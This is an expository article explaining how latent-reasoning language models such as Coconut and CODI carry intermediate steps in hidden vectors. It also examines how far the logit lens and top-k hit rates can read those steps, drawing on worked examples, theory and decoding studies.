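# Reading Continuous Latent Reasoning with the Logit Lens

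## How latent reasoning works and how the logit lens reads a hidden state

In latent reasoning, a language model works through the intermediate steps of a problem in vectors of numbers and puts only the answer into words. Most reasoning models instead write their steps out as text, called a chain of thought, which a person can read and check. To find out what a latent reasoning model's vectors hold, researchers usually use the logit lens. They multiply a hidden vector by the model's output matrix and list the vocabulary entries that score highest. On a word problem whose solution goes from 30 and 40 to 70, those lists can show the three numbers in that order. It is harder to tell whether the lists show the model's reasoning, and the answer depends on how the model produces the vectors.

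### From a token to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, numbers and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that latent reasoning researchers still use often, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model's embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for each token, with 768 numbers per row in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest. The model first looks up the row for each input token and adds a vector that encodes the token's position.

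Given the text "10 × 3 =", the model predicts the next token from the vector at the equals sign. This vector passes through a stack of layers (12 in the smallest GPT-2, 48 in the largest), each with two components. An attention component brings in information from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward network works on this position alone. Each component computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents the whole architecture from that point of view. The vector that leaves the top layer is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added.

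Attention consists of several heads that work side by side. A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query q, a key k and a value v. To update position t, it scores every position j up to and including t as

q_t · k_j / √d

where d is the length of a key. The softmax function turns these scores into weights: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the weights add up to 1. The head then adds the weighted sum of the values, after one more matrix multiplication, to the stream at t. Positions later than t get no weight at all. Since no position can look ahead, the keys and values of earlier positions stay the same as the text grows, and the software that runs the model stores them in a key-value cache so as not to compute them again. Later positions draw on earlier ones through this cache.

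After the top layer comes the final normalisation, LN, which brings the vector to a standard scale. Then the model multiplies by the unembedding matrix W_U. This matrix has one row per vocabulary token, the token's unembedding direction, and the dot product of that row with the normalised vector is the token's score, or logit. A last softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p = softmax(W_U LN(h))

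Suppose, with invented numbers, the normalised hidden vector is (1.2, 0, −1.2) and the vocabulary has three tokens: "30" with direction (2, 0, −1), "40" with (1, 1, 0) and "whereas" with (−1, 0, 0). The logits are 3.6, 1.2 and −1.2, which the softmax converts to probabilities of about 91% for "30", about 8% for "40" and under 1% for "whereas". A token scores high when the hidden vector lies along its direction.

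In ordinary generation, the software picks one token, looks up its embedding and feeds that in at the next position. The next input leaves out everything else the final vector contained, such as the runner-up tokens and their relative strength.

### The Coconut loop and its curriculum

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, cut out the picking of a token. Their method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), takes the last hidden state at one position and uses it directly as the input at the next. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) has a compact notation that covers this and similar methods. If h_t is the hidden state that comes out at position t, the next input is

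e_(t+1) = g(h_t)

and in Coconut g changes nothing. Each vector that goes round the loop in this way is a latent thought. A special marker after the question switches the loop on. If the question and this marker take up positions 1 to i, the inputs are the embeddings of those tokens, then h_i, then h_(i+1), and so on, until a second marker switches the model back to writing. The vectors have already passed the final normalisation, which keeps them from growing too large to serve as inputs.

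A latent position thus passes on both its final vector, which becomes the next input, and a set of cached keys and values. Each layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream entering that layer, and the final vector never enters the cache. A method that reads only the final vector therefore captures only part of what the position passes on.

A pretrained GPT-2 has never received a hidden state as an input, so it has to learn how to use one. Hao and colleagues train it in stages, starting with fully written solutions. At stage k they replace the first k written steps with k × c latent thoughts, where c is the number of thoughts per step. For arithmetic they set c = 2, so at the first stage two latent thoughts replace step one and the model has to write the solution from step two onwards. By the third stage, six thoughts replace the first three steps. One further stage removes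 any text that remains before the answer. For logic puzzles they use c = 1 and six stages of five epochs (passes through the training data) each, then continue training at the last stage up to 50 epochs in total.

The training loss covers only the text after the latent thoughts, so it never compares a thought with a token. Hao and colleagues stress that this objective trains a thought to make the following text easier to predict, not to compress the written step it replaced. The written steps still matter. On GSM8k, a standard set of grade-school word problems, the GPT-2 version of Coconut answers 34.1% correctly, against 16.5% for a model trained on questions and answers alone and 42.9% for one that writes its steps. A Coconut model that skipped the stages and used only latent thoughts from the start reached 14.4%, so the loop by itself did not improve accuracy here.

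Training is slow because each thought depends on the one before it, so n thoughts take n passes through the network, plus a final pass for the loss. At test time, the model could in principle determine when to stop. Hao and colleagues tried a small classifier for this, found that a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well, and kept that.

### CODI: learning from a written solution in one stage

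Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, suspected that the staged curriculum held Coconut back, because a model can forget at one stage what it learned at another. Their method trains one network in two modes at once. In teacher mode, the network receives the question and the written steps and learns to predict the steps and the answer token by token. In student mode, it receives the question, produces six latent thoughts and learns to predict the answer. The two methods therefore introduce latent thoughts on different schedules. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) compares them on logic puzzles, where its Coconut models replace one written step with a latent thought every five epochs, while its CODI models have all six latent positions throughout training.

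A third loss connects the two modes. Both end with the phrase "The answer is:", and at the colon the teacher's hidden state has drawn on the written steps through attention. Shen and colleagues make the student's state at that colon match it, layer by layer:

L_KD = (1/M) Σ_l | sg[h_teacher,l] − h_student,l |

Here M is the number of layers, the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences, and sg ("stop gradient") means that this matching loss adjusts only the student's state, not the teacher's. The total loss is a weighted sum of the teacher's prediction loss, the student's prediction loss and the matching loss. All three weights are 1 for GPT-2. For Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model from Meta, the matching loss has a weight of 20 because its raw values are much smaller.

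Shen and colleagues delete the last written step from the teacher's text. If they kept it, the teacher could copy the result straight to the colon, and its hidden state there would carry little of the reasoning. Keeping the step lowers GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8k from 43.7% to 31.7%, and dropping the matching loss altogether lowers it to 24.5%. CODI also passes each latent thought through a small two-layer network, followed by a normalisation, before the model takes it in again. This learned network is CODI's g in the notation above, and removing it lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point.

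Shen and colleagues decode CODI's hidden state h_t as they would decode a state about to produce a word. This is the vector before the small network transforms it, whereas the next position receives the transformed vector, g(h_t). In Coconut, the decoded vector is also the one passed to the next position.

CODI's loss, like Coconut's, does not require latent thoughts to resemble tokens. It is computed on the answer and on the hidden states at the colon, so training changes the thoughts only insofar as they help with those. At test time, the model produces its six thoughts, the software inserts the end marker, and the model generates the answer. Liang and Pan (2026) explain in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* that the answer position can attend to the cached keys and values of the question, every latent position and the end marker. Because the question is still available, a model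 can solve part of a problem at the answer position without having stored that part in a thought.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in a post titled *interpreting GPT*, well before anyone trained Coconut or CODI. The post asked what happens if one takes the vector from the middle of GPT-2, skips the remaining layers and decodes it as if it had come out at the top. In Liang and Pan's notation, for the residual stream h at layer l and position t, the operation is

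p(l, t) = softmax(W_U LN(h(l, t)))

with a constant bias added to the logits in models that have one. The formula is the model's ordinary output step, applied to a vector that was not going to be output. Normalisation comes first because, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) explains, training fits the unembedding matrix to normalised vectors. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the prediction the model would make if no later layer added anything more to the residual stream.

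The logit lens gave meaningful results on GPT-2. nostalgebraist ran the model on part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract and printed the top token at every other layer. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, with the right part of speech or style, and then better ones. In many places the final prediction was among the leading candidates by the middle of the network. After "an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" at some layers before the model reached the correct "oregressive". The tokens hardly ever resembled the input word at that position. Not every prediction formed gradually. In a sentence that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed it only in the very last layers.

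nostalgebraist's explanation for why the trick works at all starts from the residual stream. Each layer adds to the vector and does not replace it, so all layers tend to keep to one system of coordinates, and the unembedding matrix is at home in that system. The post also carries a warning that the lens extracts some of the information in a vector and leaves the rest unseen. Later researchers built a refinement, the tuned lens, which passes the vector through a learned map for its layer before decoding.

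nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to intermediate layers of a model writing ordinary text, where decoding the top layer gives the model's actual prediction. Most studies of Coconut and CODI instead decode the top layer at a latent position, which produces the vector that is fed back into the model. The lens skips no layers in this case, but it adds a decoding step that the model omits at these positions and that no loss has trained for them. Hao and colleagues note that the next-token distribution is undefined during latent reasoning, but that one can still compute softmax(W_U h) as a probe. The formula omits a second normalisation because Coconut's thoughts have already been normalised. They decoded a thought this way for one word problem and found intermediate quantities of the calculation.

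Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, apply the same top-layer reading, which remains the usual choice, to more than a thousand problems. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) keeps the single best token for each thought, and *Latent Path Exploration via Potential-Guided Subtrajectory Balance* (2026) lists the best three. Liang and Pan instead decode every layer of a small three-layer CODI model and average the probability of the correct intermediate value over the layers. Their figures can therefore reflect a value that is legible in a middle layer but no longer legible at the top, which a top-layer reading would miss.

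### The tasks

Three sets of problems recur in this literature. GSM8k-Aug enlarges the GSM8k training set to about 385,000 problems, generated with GPT-4, and keeps the original 1,319 test problems. Most studies use a version whose written solutions contain only equations. In one problem, a man cuts his grass to 2 inches each time it reaches 4 inches. The grass grows half an inch a month, each cut costs $100, and the question is how much he pays per year. The solution is 4 − 2 = 2, 2 / 0.5 = 4, 12 / 4 = 3, 100 × 3 = 300. A correct sequence of this kind is called a gold trace, and researchers use it to determine which numbers to look for in the thoughts.

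PrOntoQA and ProsQA use invented categories instead of numbers. A PrOntoQA problem lists about two dozen statements, such as "Each yumpus is a lorpus" and "Every lorpus is floral", states that Stella is a zumpus, and asks whether it is true or false that Stella is not floral. The model has to follow a chain of six steps from zumpus to floral. Hao and colleagues built ProsQA to require more planning. Its questions offer two categories, as in "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" The gold trace for that question is that Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus. Each problem is based on a network with an average of 23 entities and categories and 36 links between them. The network has a path from Tom to the correct category but not to the wrong one, and many side branches that don't lead to the answer.

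Category names such as "lempus" are harder to read with the lens than small numbers are. The lens returns one token per vector, and GPT-2 has a single token for "30" but splits "lempus" into several. To measure how likely the model was to write a given category after a latent thought, Hao and colleagues had to multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in its name.

### A successful reading

Dilgren and Wiegreffe illustrate the method with a problem from the GSM8k test set. Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku. How long did she take to solve 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus? The gold trace is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. A Coconut model built on the smallest GPT-2 answered 70, and the logit lens gave the following tokens for its latent thoughts.

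| Latent thought | Top token | Numbers from the gold trace in second or third place |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | answer marker | 3, 10 |
| 1 | 30 | none |
| 2 | end-of-text marker | none |
| 3 | answer marker | 5, 8 |
| 4 | 40 | none |
| 5 | answer marker | 30 |
| 6 | 70 | 70 again |

(The answer marker is the symbol that precedes the answer in the training data. The repeated 70 is probably the same number with a space in front of it, for which GPT-2 has a separate token. The model feeds back only thoughts 0 to 5; after thought 6 the end marker takes the next input position.)

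From top to bottom, the table closely follows the written solution. The factors 3 and 10 appear one thought before their product, and 5 and 8 appear one thought before theirs. The 30 then reappears just before the sum. No multiplication or plus sign appears with these numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that the thoughts seldom show operators, so the reader has to infer the operation from the numbers. Thought 2 adds nothing recognisable, and its third-ranked token is "whereas". They chose this example for display, from a problem that the model got right.

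### The top-k hit rate

To go from one table to a general finding, researchers count. They fix an expected token for each case, usually an intermediate result from the gold trace, rank the whole vocabulary by score, and check whether the expected token is among the first k:

top-k hit rate = (cases in which the expected token ranks k or better) / (all cases)

In Carmen's problem, the three results (30, 40 and 70) are all hits at k = 1. The four numbers from the question (10, 3, 5 and 8) are all misses at k = 1 and hits at k = 3. A larger k finds more of the problem's numbers but also more unrelated tokens, such as 300 and 370, the tenth-ranked tokens for thoughts 1 and 6. Shen and colleagues use k = 5 and Dilgren and Wiegreffe use k = 10, while *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* accepts only the top token. Hit rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies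 use the same k and agree on whether a hit may occur at any latent position or must occur at a particular one, or in the right order.

Numbers that span several tokens also need a rule for when they count as read. Llama models split any number above 999 into several tokens, and *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* counts such a number as read when its first token matches. Dilgren and Wiegreffe let the first non-zero integer token stand for the whole number, so a thought that decodes to "5" counts as a hit for both 5 and 0.5.

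## Theory: why a latent state need not point at a vocabulary token

The logit lens shows a result only when the hidden vector lies along the unembedding direction of a token that names the result. Training aligns the vector this way at positions where the model writes text. Neither Coconut nor CODI has a loss that directly does this at latent positions, so a thought can hold a result in a form that the lens does not show. However, the models' pretraining and shared layers, among other features, pull the thoughts towards token directions. Theory alone therefore cannot determine how readable a given model's thoughts will be.

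### What the loss rewards

Let x be the normalised vector that leaves the top layer, w_v the unembedding direction of token v, and y the correct next token. Where the model writes text, the training loss is −log p(y), and reducing it pushes x in the direction

w_y − Σ_v p(v) w_v

This pushes the final vector towards the correct token and away from the average of the tokens the model currently predicts. Pretraining repeats this push at every position of an enormous body of text, so final vectors at text positions decode well.

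A latent thought h_t receives no push of this kind. It influences the loss only by becoming the next input, e_(t+1) = g(h_t), so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂h_t = J_gᵀ ∂L/∂e_(t+1)

where J_g is the matrix of derivatives of g (in Coconut, the identity). The last factor measures how a change in the next input would change the loss at later positions. It contains no comparison between h_t and the token for an intermediate result. In Carmen's problem, a thought that carries the 30 serves its purpose if later layers can add 40 to it and get 70, whether "30" ranks first in the vocabulary or thousandth.

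Hao and colleagues present this freedom as an advantage because the model may find a better representation of a reasoning step than written language. CODI's thoughts have the same freedom because the matching loss acts on the state at the colon. Shen and colleagues added the small network before the next input to help the model keep latent vectors distinct from token embeddings.

### The change-of-basis argument

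Take a trained CODI model and any invertible matrix A. Insert A after the top layer at latent positions only, so that the model produces A h_t where it used to produce h_t. Then change the small network so that it first multiplies its input by the inverse of A:

g′(A h_t) = g(A⁻¹ A h_t) = g(h_t)

The next input is unchanged, and so are the keys and values at position t, because the layers compute them before A is applied. Every later state and every answer therefore stays the same. But the lens reading changes from W_U h_t to W_U A h_t (setting normalisation aside). If A is a rotation that carries the direction of "30" onto the direction of "whereas", a thought that used to decode to "30" now decodes to "whereas", and the model still answers 70.

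The two versions give the same answers to every input. Two models with identical behaviour can therefore differ completely in how readable they are under the lens, because readability depends on how a model encodes a result. In CODI, the small network needs no extra operation to undo the change, since its first matrix multiplication can absorb A⁻¹.

Producing A h_t is harder. Real models have no spare matrix that acts at latent positions alone. The layers that compute the thoughts also compute the answer, and at answer positions the unembedding matrix has to read their output. Suppose the model applied A at every position. To keep giving the same answers, it would need the output matrix W_U A⁻¹ in place of W_U. The lens always uses the model's own output matrix, so it would compute

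W_U A⁻¹ A h_t = W_U h_t

and show the same tokens as before. A change of basis hides a result from the lens only if the model encodes results differently at latent positions and at text positions. The layers could learn to do that, because latent positions can attend to the marker that switches the loop on. But it would take up some of the network's capacity, and the loss gives no reward for it.

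Coconut is further constrained because its thoughts go straight into the ordinary first layer, which must also accept token embeddings without applying A⁻¹ to them. The argument is therefore strongest for CODI, where a separate network processes each thought before the next position receives it.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) proves that any feature a model extracts through a linear map must lie in one fixed subspace across all contexts. To see what happens without a linear map, the paper trcains a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 with a small nonlinear network in place of its output matrix. The model reached about 95% validation accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, although the nonlinear network didn't require it to, and in those runs the linear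 probe succeeded as well.

CODI reads a latent thought with a small nonlinear network, whereas Coconut passes it to the linear maps that produce queries, keys and values. Coconut should therefore tend to represent the features it uses as fixed directions, though these need not be token directions. The theorem ties a feature to the direction its reader uses, and that direction comes from the unembedding matrix only if that matrix is the reader. By this reasoning, a linear probe can work well on a latent thought even where the logit lens shows nothing relevant.

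### What a top-k list leaves out

A result can also escape the lens without any change of basis, because researchers look at a few tokens out of tens of thousands. In the smallest GPT-2, the unembedding matrix has 50,257 rows and 768 columns. If the columns are linearly independent (full column rank), the complete list of logits z = W_U x determines the normalised state:

x = (W_Uᵀ W_U)⁻¹ W_Uᵀ z

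The 50,257 logits then contain the same information as the 768 numbers of the state. Turning them into probabilities loses at most one more dimension, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. In Coconut, x is the latent thought itself. Most of the information is lost afterwards, when the researcher keeps only the top five or ten tokens.

An example with invented numbers, again without normalisation, shows what information the logit lens can miss. The vocabulary has four tokens and the state has three coordinates. The model stores a colour in the third coordinate, as 1 for red and −1 for blue.

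| Token | Unembedding direction | Logit for state (1, 0, 1) | Logit for state (1, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (2, 0, 0.1) | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| and | (1, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| red | (0, 1, 0.1) | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| blue | (0, 1, −0.1) | −0.1 | 0.1 |

"Red" scores higher than "blue" in the first state and lower in the second. A top-two list doesn't show this difference. The top two tokens are "the" and "and" in both states, which suggests that the states hold the same thing and that neither concerns colour. A linear probe on the third coordinate separates the two states perfectly. The complete logits do too, because the score of "red" minus the score of "blue" is always 0.2 times the third coordinate.

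Making the first coordinate ten times larger gives the states (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1). Now "the" has more than 99.99% of the probability in both, and the probe works exactly as before. So the logit lens can assign nearly all the probability to one token even when the vector also carries a second, independent piece of information.

With a real vocabulary, the truncation is far more severe. An ordered list of ten GPT-2 tokens can convey at most about 156 bits (ten times the base-2 logarithm of 50,257), while a vector of 768 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes 12,288 bits. Much of that capacity may hold nothing useful, but a change in the vector shows up in the list only if it alters the top ten tokens or their order.

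Researchers can recover some of the lost information if they know which tokens to compare. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, do this for ProsQA by considering only the categories that occur in the problem and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. In the four-token example, restricting the comparison to "red" and "blue" in the same way would reveal the colour. This works only if researchers guess the right candidates and the model has used those tokens' directions. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, reports that ordinary language models can represent an accurate count along a direction nearly perpendicular to the rows for the digit tokens.

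### Why arbitrary symbols should be harder to read

The number 30 has a token, and pretraining has already connected that token's direction with arithmetic. An invented category such as "brimpus" gets its meaning only from the problem, so the model has more freedom in how it represents the category.

The model may store the category's position in the question instead of its name. Carmen's question never mentions the number 30, so the model has to store that value, but every category in a ProsQA solution appears in the question. A thought could therefore in principle hold a pointer to the category, and a later attention head could fetch the name. No vocabulary token means "the target of the ninth link", so the lens would return something unrelated.

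Ordinary language models use codes of this kind. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2024) studied texts that describe several entities, where the model has to remember which attribute belongs to which entity. By changing internal activations and observing how the answers changed, they found that models mark an entity and its attribute with a matching pair of vectors, which they call binding IDs. Random vectors do not work as IDs, but vectors between two valid IDs, or beyond them on the same line, often do. Models can distinguish two IDs only if they are far enough apart. The IDs often transfer between tasks, so they are unlikely to depend on the particular names in the text.

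Later work qualifies the idea that position alone identifies an entity. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) considers a list of facts such as "Ann loves pie", followed by the question "Who loves pie?", and distinguishes three ways to retrieve "Ann". A positional mechanism uses the fact's place in the list. A lexical mechanism uses the word "pie" to find the fact that contains it. A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that comes from "Ann" and leads back to "Ann", and it fails if "Ann" is absent from the text. A purely positional code has no corresponding token for a logit lens to show, but the lexical code might appear as "pie" and the reflexive code as "Ann".

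*Mixing Mechanisms* reports that as lists get longer, the positional mechanism becomes unreliable for items in the middle, and models supplement it with other mechanisms. If latent reasoning models do the same, position alone should not be enough for the roughly 36 links of a ProsQA problem, and some trace of the names should remain. Both papers study models that read and write ordinary text, so it is still a hypothesis that latent thoughts use such codes.

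A model may also encode a name differently according to its role. In "every terpus is a brimpus", the terpus is the source of the link and the brimpus its target. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, analyse a simplified transformer that stores both at the marker ending the link, as the sum

E_s(terpus) + E(brimpus)

E is the ordinary token embedding, which also serves for decoding, and E_s is a second code, perpendicular to all the token embeddings, for nodes acting as sources. Decoding this vector gives "brimpus" a score of 1 and "terpus" a score of 0, although the model uses both. This separation is part of the mathematical set-up, and it is again a hypothesis that trained latent reasoning models separate roles so cleanly in their thoughts.

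Names that span several tokens are hard to read with the lens even if latent thoughts align with tokens the way ordinary final vectors do. When GPT-2 is about to write "lempus", its final vector points to the first fragment of the name, and later positions supply the rest. A latent thought aligned in the same way would show the first fragment at best, so the lens could not distinguish two categories that begin with the same fragment. The thought might not even favour the first fragment. Because the model will never write the name from that position, it may store the name as a unit that resembles none of its fragments, though this is conjecture.

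Some intermediate states have no name. Suppose a problem asks where three balls are after a series of swaps between three boxes. A written solution could number the six possible arrangements from 1 to 6, but pretraining gives a language model no reason to represent the fourth arrangement with the direction of "4". The model may instead track each ball separately and work out the number only if it has to write it. A search for "4" in the thoughts would then fail even though they contained the complete arrangement. This too is a hypothesis, and a low hit rate would not by itself confirm it, since the hit rate could also be low because the thoughts contain no arrangement.

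### What pulls latent thoughts towards token directions

The loss doesn't require latent thoughts to point at vocabulary tokens, but they may stay near token directions because they start there. Once a pretrained GPT-2 has learned the written solutions, its final vector just before a step decodes to that step's first token. Coconut's curriculum then starts feeding such vectors back as inputs. Later training can move them, but only as far as this reduces the loss.

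The same network also still writes reasoning steps in words, in Coconut's intermediate stages and in CODI's teacher mode. By the change-of-basis argument, a latent result would then be unreadable with the logit lens only if the network used different encodings at text and latent positions. Reusing the text encoding is simpler. This reason for sharing an encoding is weaker in Coconut's last stage, when only the answer remains in words.

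GPT-2 adds a third influence through its tied matrices: a single matrix serves as both embedding and unembedding. The row that gives "30" its score at the output is also the vector that the model receives when "30" appears in the input. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues cite this to justify the lens for Coconut, since a token's score then measures how much the thought resembles that token's embedding. The measure is rough, because

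logit of v = ‖w_v‖ ‖x‖ cos(w_v, x)

and so a token with a long row has an advantage over one with a short row at the same angle.

Tying the input and output embeddings also favors thoughts that stay near tokens, because the first layer of a pretrained GPT-2 has only processed token embeddings (with positions added). If a thought points along the row for "30", the next position receives an input similar to the embedding of "30", which the pretrained layers can already process. In a model with separate matrices, the same thought would resemble the output row for "30" but not necessarily the input row. CODI's small network weakens this connection even in GPT-2, because it can turn a thought that resembles no token into a usable input, or turn a thought that resembles a token into an input that resembles none.

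Some evidence suggests that ordinary models reuse a token's direction for the concept behind it. Saurez and colleagues compared the internal vector for a word such as "France" with vectors for descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". On four datasets with Llama 3 8B, descriptions matched the right word more closely than the wrong ones in 86% to 98% of the attention heads. But these vectors come from the outputs of attention heads inside the network, so the finding is better evidence for a shared code for words and descriptions than for the logit lens.

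### A construction in which thoughts are sums of tokens

A latent thought can be fully readable and still do something that written text cannot do in one token. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove this for graph reachability, the problem that underlies ProsQA: which of two candidate nodes lies on a path of one-way links from a starting node. Zhu and colleagues specify weights for a two-layer transformer whose thought after c steps is

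h_c = (1 / √|V_c|) Σ_{v ∈ V_c} u_v

where V_c is the set of nodes reachable within c links, |V_c| is the number of nodes in it, and u_v is the embedding of node v. All embeddings have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The name for such a weighted sum is a superposition.

In one step of the search, attention heads in the first layer copy the source and target of each link to the marker that ends the link, into parts of the vector that token embeddings leave at zero. In the second layer, the current thought is the query and the stored sources are the keys. A link whose source is already in the sum gets a high attention score, and attention adds its target to the thought. A feed-forward network then removes nodes whose weight falls below a threshold and makes the remaining weights equal, and normalisation rescales the vector to length 1. After the last thought, the model checks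 at the answer position which candidate the sum contains.

The search follows all branches at once, so it takes about as many thoughts as the graph's diameter, the length of the longest shortest path between any two nodes. For fixed-depth transformers that write out their steps, the best result Zhu and colleagues know of takes on the order of n² steps for a graph with n nodes.

If the decoding matrix consists of the same embeddings, the lens gives every reachable node a score of 1/√|V_c| and every other node a score of zero. With four reachable nodes, each scores 0.5. With sixteen, each scores 0.25, and a top-ten list omits six of them, so whether the correct next node appears depends on how ties are broken. In a model that searched this way, the top-k hit rate would fall as the search widened, even though each thought still contained the correct node.

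This clarity depends on assumptions that GPT-2 does not meet. Perpendicular embeddings require at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, but GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and only 768 dimensions, so adding one token's embedding to a sum also raises the scores of other tokens. In the construction, each node is also a single token, and Zhu and colleagues did the same in their experiments by giving every node its own vocabulary entry. Even in the construction, the lens cannot read the copies of sources and targets, because they sit in dimensions that no token embedding uses. The complete logits do not determine the state there either, because the state vector has more dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so the decoding matrix cannot have full column rank.

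The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will produce them, so Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA problems of three or four steps. The model's thoughts resembled reachable nodes more than unreachable ones. They resembled nodes at the edge of the search even more, and nodes on the correct path most of all, so they weighted the reachable nodes less evenly than the thoughts in the construction did.

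In *Emergence of Superposition*, Zhu and colleagues explain why the other branches survive when training presents only one correct path. Unlike the original Coconut loss, the loss they analyse passes the newest thought at each stage through the token matrix and compares the result with the next node on the correct path. Earlier thoughts receive no loss of their own, but each was the newest at a previous stage. The difference matters for the lens because this training rewards token alignment.

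Their formula for the score of node v in the next thought is

β_v = λ_v + μ Σ_{u → v} λ_u

Here λ_u is the weight of node u in the current thought (zero if the search has not reached it), the sum runs over the nodes with a link to v, and μ is how strongly a thought attends to matching links. Suppose the thought holds three nodes with weight 0.58 each, and the search has not yet reached nodes P and Q. P has links from two of the three nodes, so it scores 1.15μ. Q has a link from only one, so it scores 0.58μ.

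If the correct path runs through Q, training first raises μ, because this lifts Q above the nodes that the search cannot reach. Beyond a certain value, raising μ helps P more than Q and increases the loss, so μ settles at that value and both nodes remain in the sum. If the correct path runs through the node with the most incoming links, μ grows without limit and that node dominates the sum.

The experiments are consistent with the first case. In a trained two-layer model, the measured counterpart of μ rose for about 125 epochs and then levelled off. When Zhu and colleagues instead trained with a loss that rewards any reachable node, it kept rising to much higher values.

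### Commitment to one token in the final layers

Most Coconut and CODI models start from pretrained networks, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues argue that pretraining works against superposition. Next-token prediction trains a model to settle on one token by the time it reaches the output. They propose that a model trained this way will turn a mixture of possibilities into something close to a single token in its last layers, even at positions where it outputs no token.

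To test this, they gave mixtures of tokens to Pythia-1B, an open model with published checkpoints from its training. Each mixture was the plain average of k randomly chosen token embeddings. They applied the logit lens at successive layers and measured the entropy of the resulting distribution,

H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token has the same share. For every k, the entropy fell sharply in the final layers. In a copy of the model with random weights, it stayed near the maximum throughout. Checkpoints from different points in pretraining showed the final entropy starting near the maximum and declining gradually as the model saw more text.

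The comparison with random weights rules out the architecture as the sole cause, and the checkpoints link the effect to pretraining. They don't show that the model would treat a meaningful mixture, such as two plausible next steps, like an average of unrelated tokens. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested a closer case with Soft Thinking, a training-free method that feeds back an average of token embeddings weighted by the tokens' predicted probabilities. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, these averages were already nearly single tokens, so the researchers repeated the test with equal weights on the 3, 10 or 15 most likely tokens. The internal states in the middle layers still became almost identical to those for the top token alone, which supports a general collapse of mixtures more than a special role for the final layers.

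For Coconut, they report that the drop in entropy at the last layer persists after fine-tuning GPT-2. The caption of the corresponding plot in their appendix instead describes low entropy at latent positions in all layers. In both descriptions, entropy is low at the last layer, where most researchers read the thoughts. The lens should therefore return a token with high probability for a fine-tuned Coconut thought, whether or not that token names a step of the reasoning.

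A vector with low entropy can still hold other information. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues define superposition in terms of tokens, as a state that encodes a distribution over several possible continuations. In the four-token example, the states (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) have almost no entropy, but the third coordinate still holds the colour, and any later layer can read it there.

Next-token training also cannot fully explain the collapse. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, first on written solutions and then with latent thoughts. Their latent thoughts still gave substantial probability to several candidate nodes. These models had a vocabulary of 40 tokens and learned a single task, so they differ from GPT-2 in more than their lack of pretraining on general text.

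## Decoding studies where intermediate results are ordinary numbers or words

The logit lens is most likely to work when intermediate results are numbers or common words, because these have their own tokens. When Coconut or CODI solves a grade-school arithmetic problem correctly, the lens usually finds the intermediate results among the top tokens of the model's latent thoughts. How often it does so depends on the model, the length of the solution and the criterion for counting a result as found. There are fewer measurements on language tasks, and they are harder to interpret.

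### Intermediate results in CODI

When Shen and colleagues introduced CODI, they checked how often its decoded thoughts matched the intermediate results of the written solution. For each problem the model answered correctly, they listed the five highest-scoring tokens for each of its six thoughts and compared the numbers there with those results. The results matched in 97.1% of problems with one step, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three. If a match requires every result in a solution, the rate will fall somewhat as steps are added. With a 97.1% chance of finding each result, independently of the others, both results would turn up in 94% of two-step problems and all three in 92% of three-step problems. The measured rates fall faster than that, so each result seems to be harder to find in a longer solution.

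They also recorded which earlier tokens each thought attended to most. In their worked example, the second thought attends to a "1" and a "7" and decodes to "7". No operator appears in the reading, so they infer that the layers carried out the multiplication implicitly. But the model could instead have copied the 7, which would give the same reading because 1 × 7 is 7. They also found thoughts with seemingly meaningless tokens between the ones with recognisable results. They suggest that these are placeholders, or transitional states in a calculation that needs more than one pass through the network.

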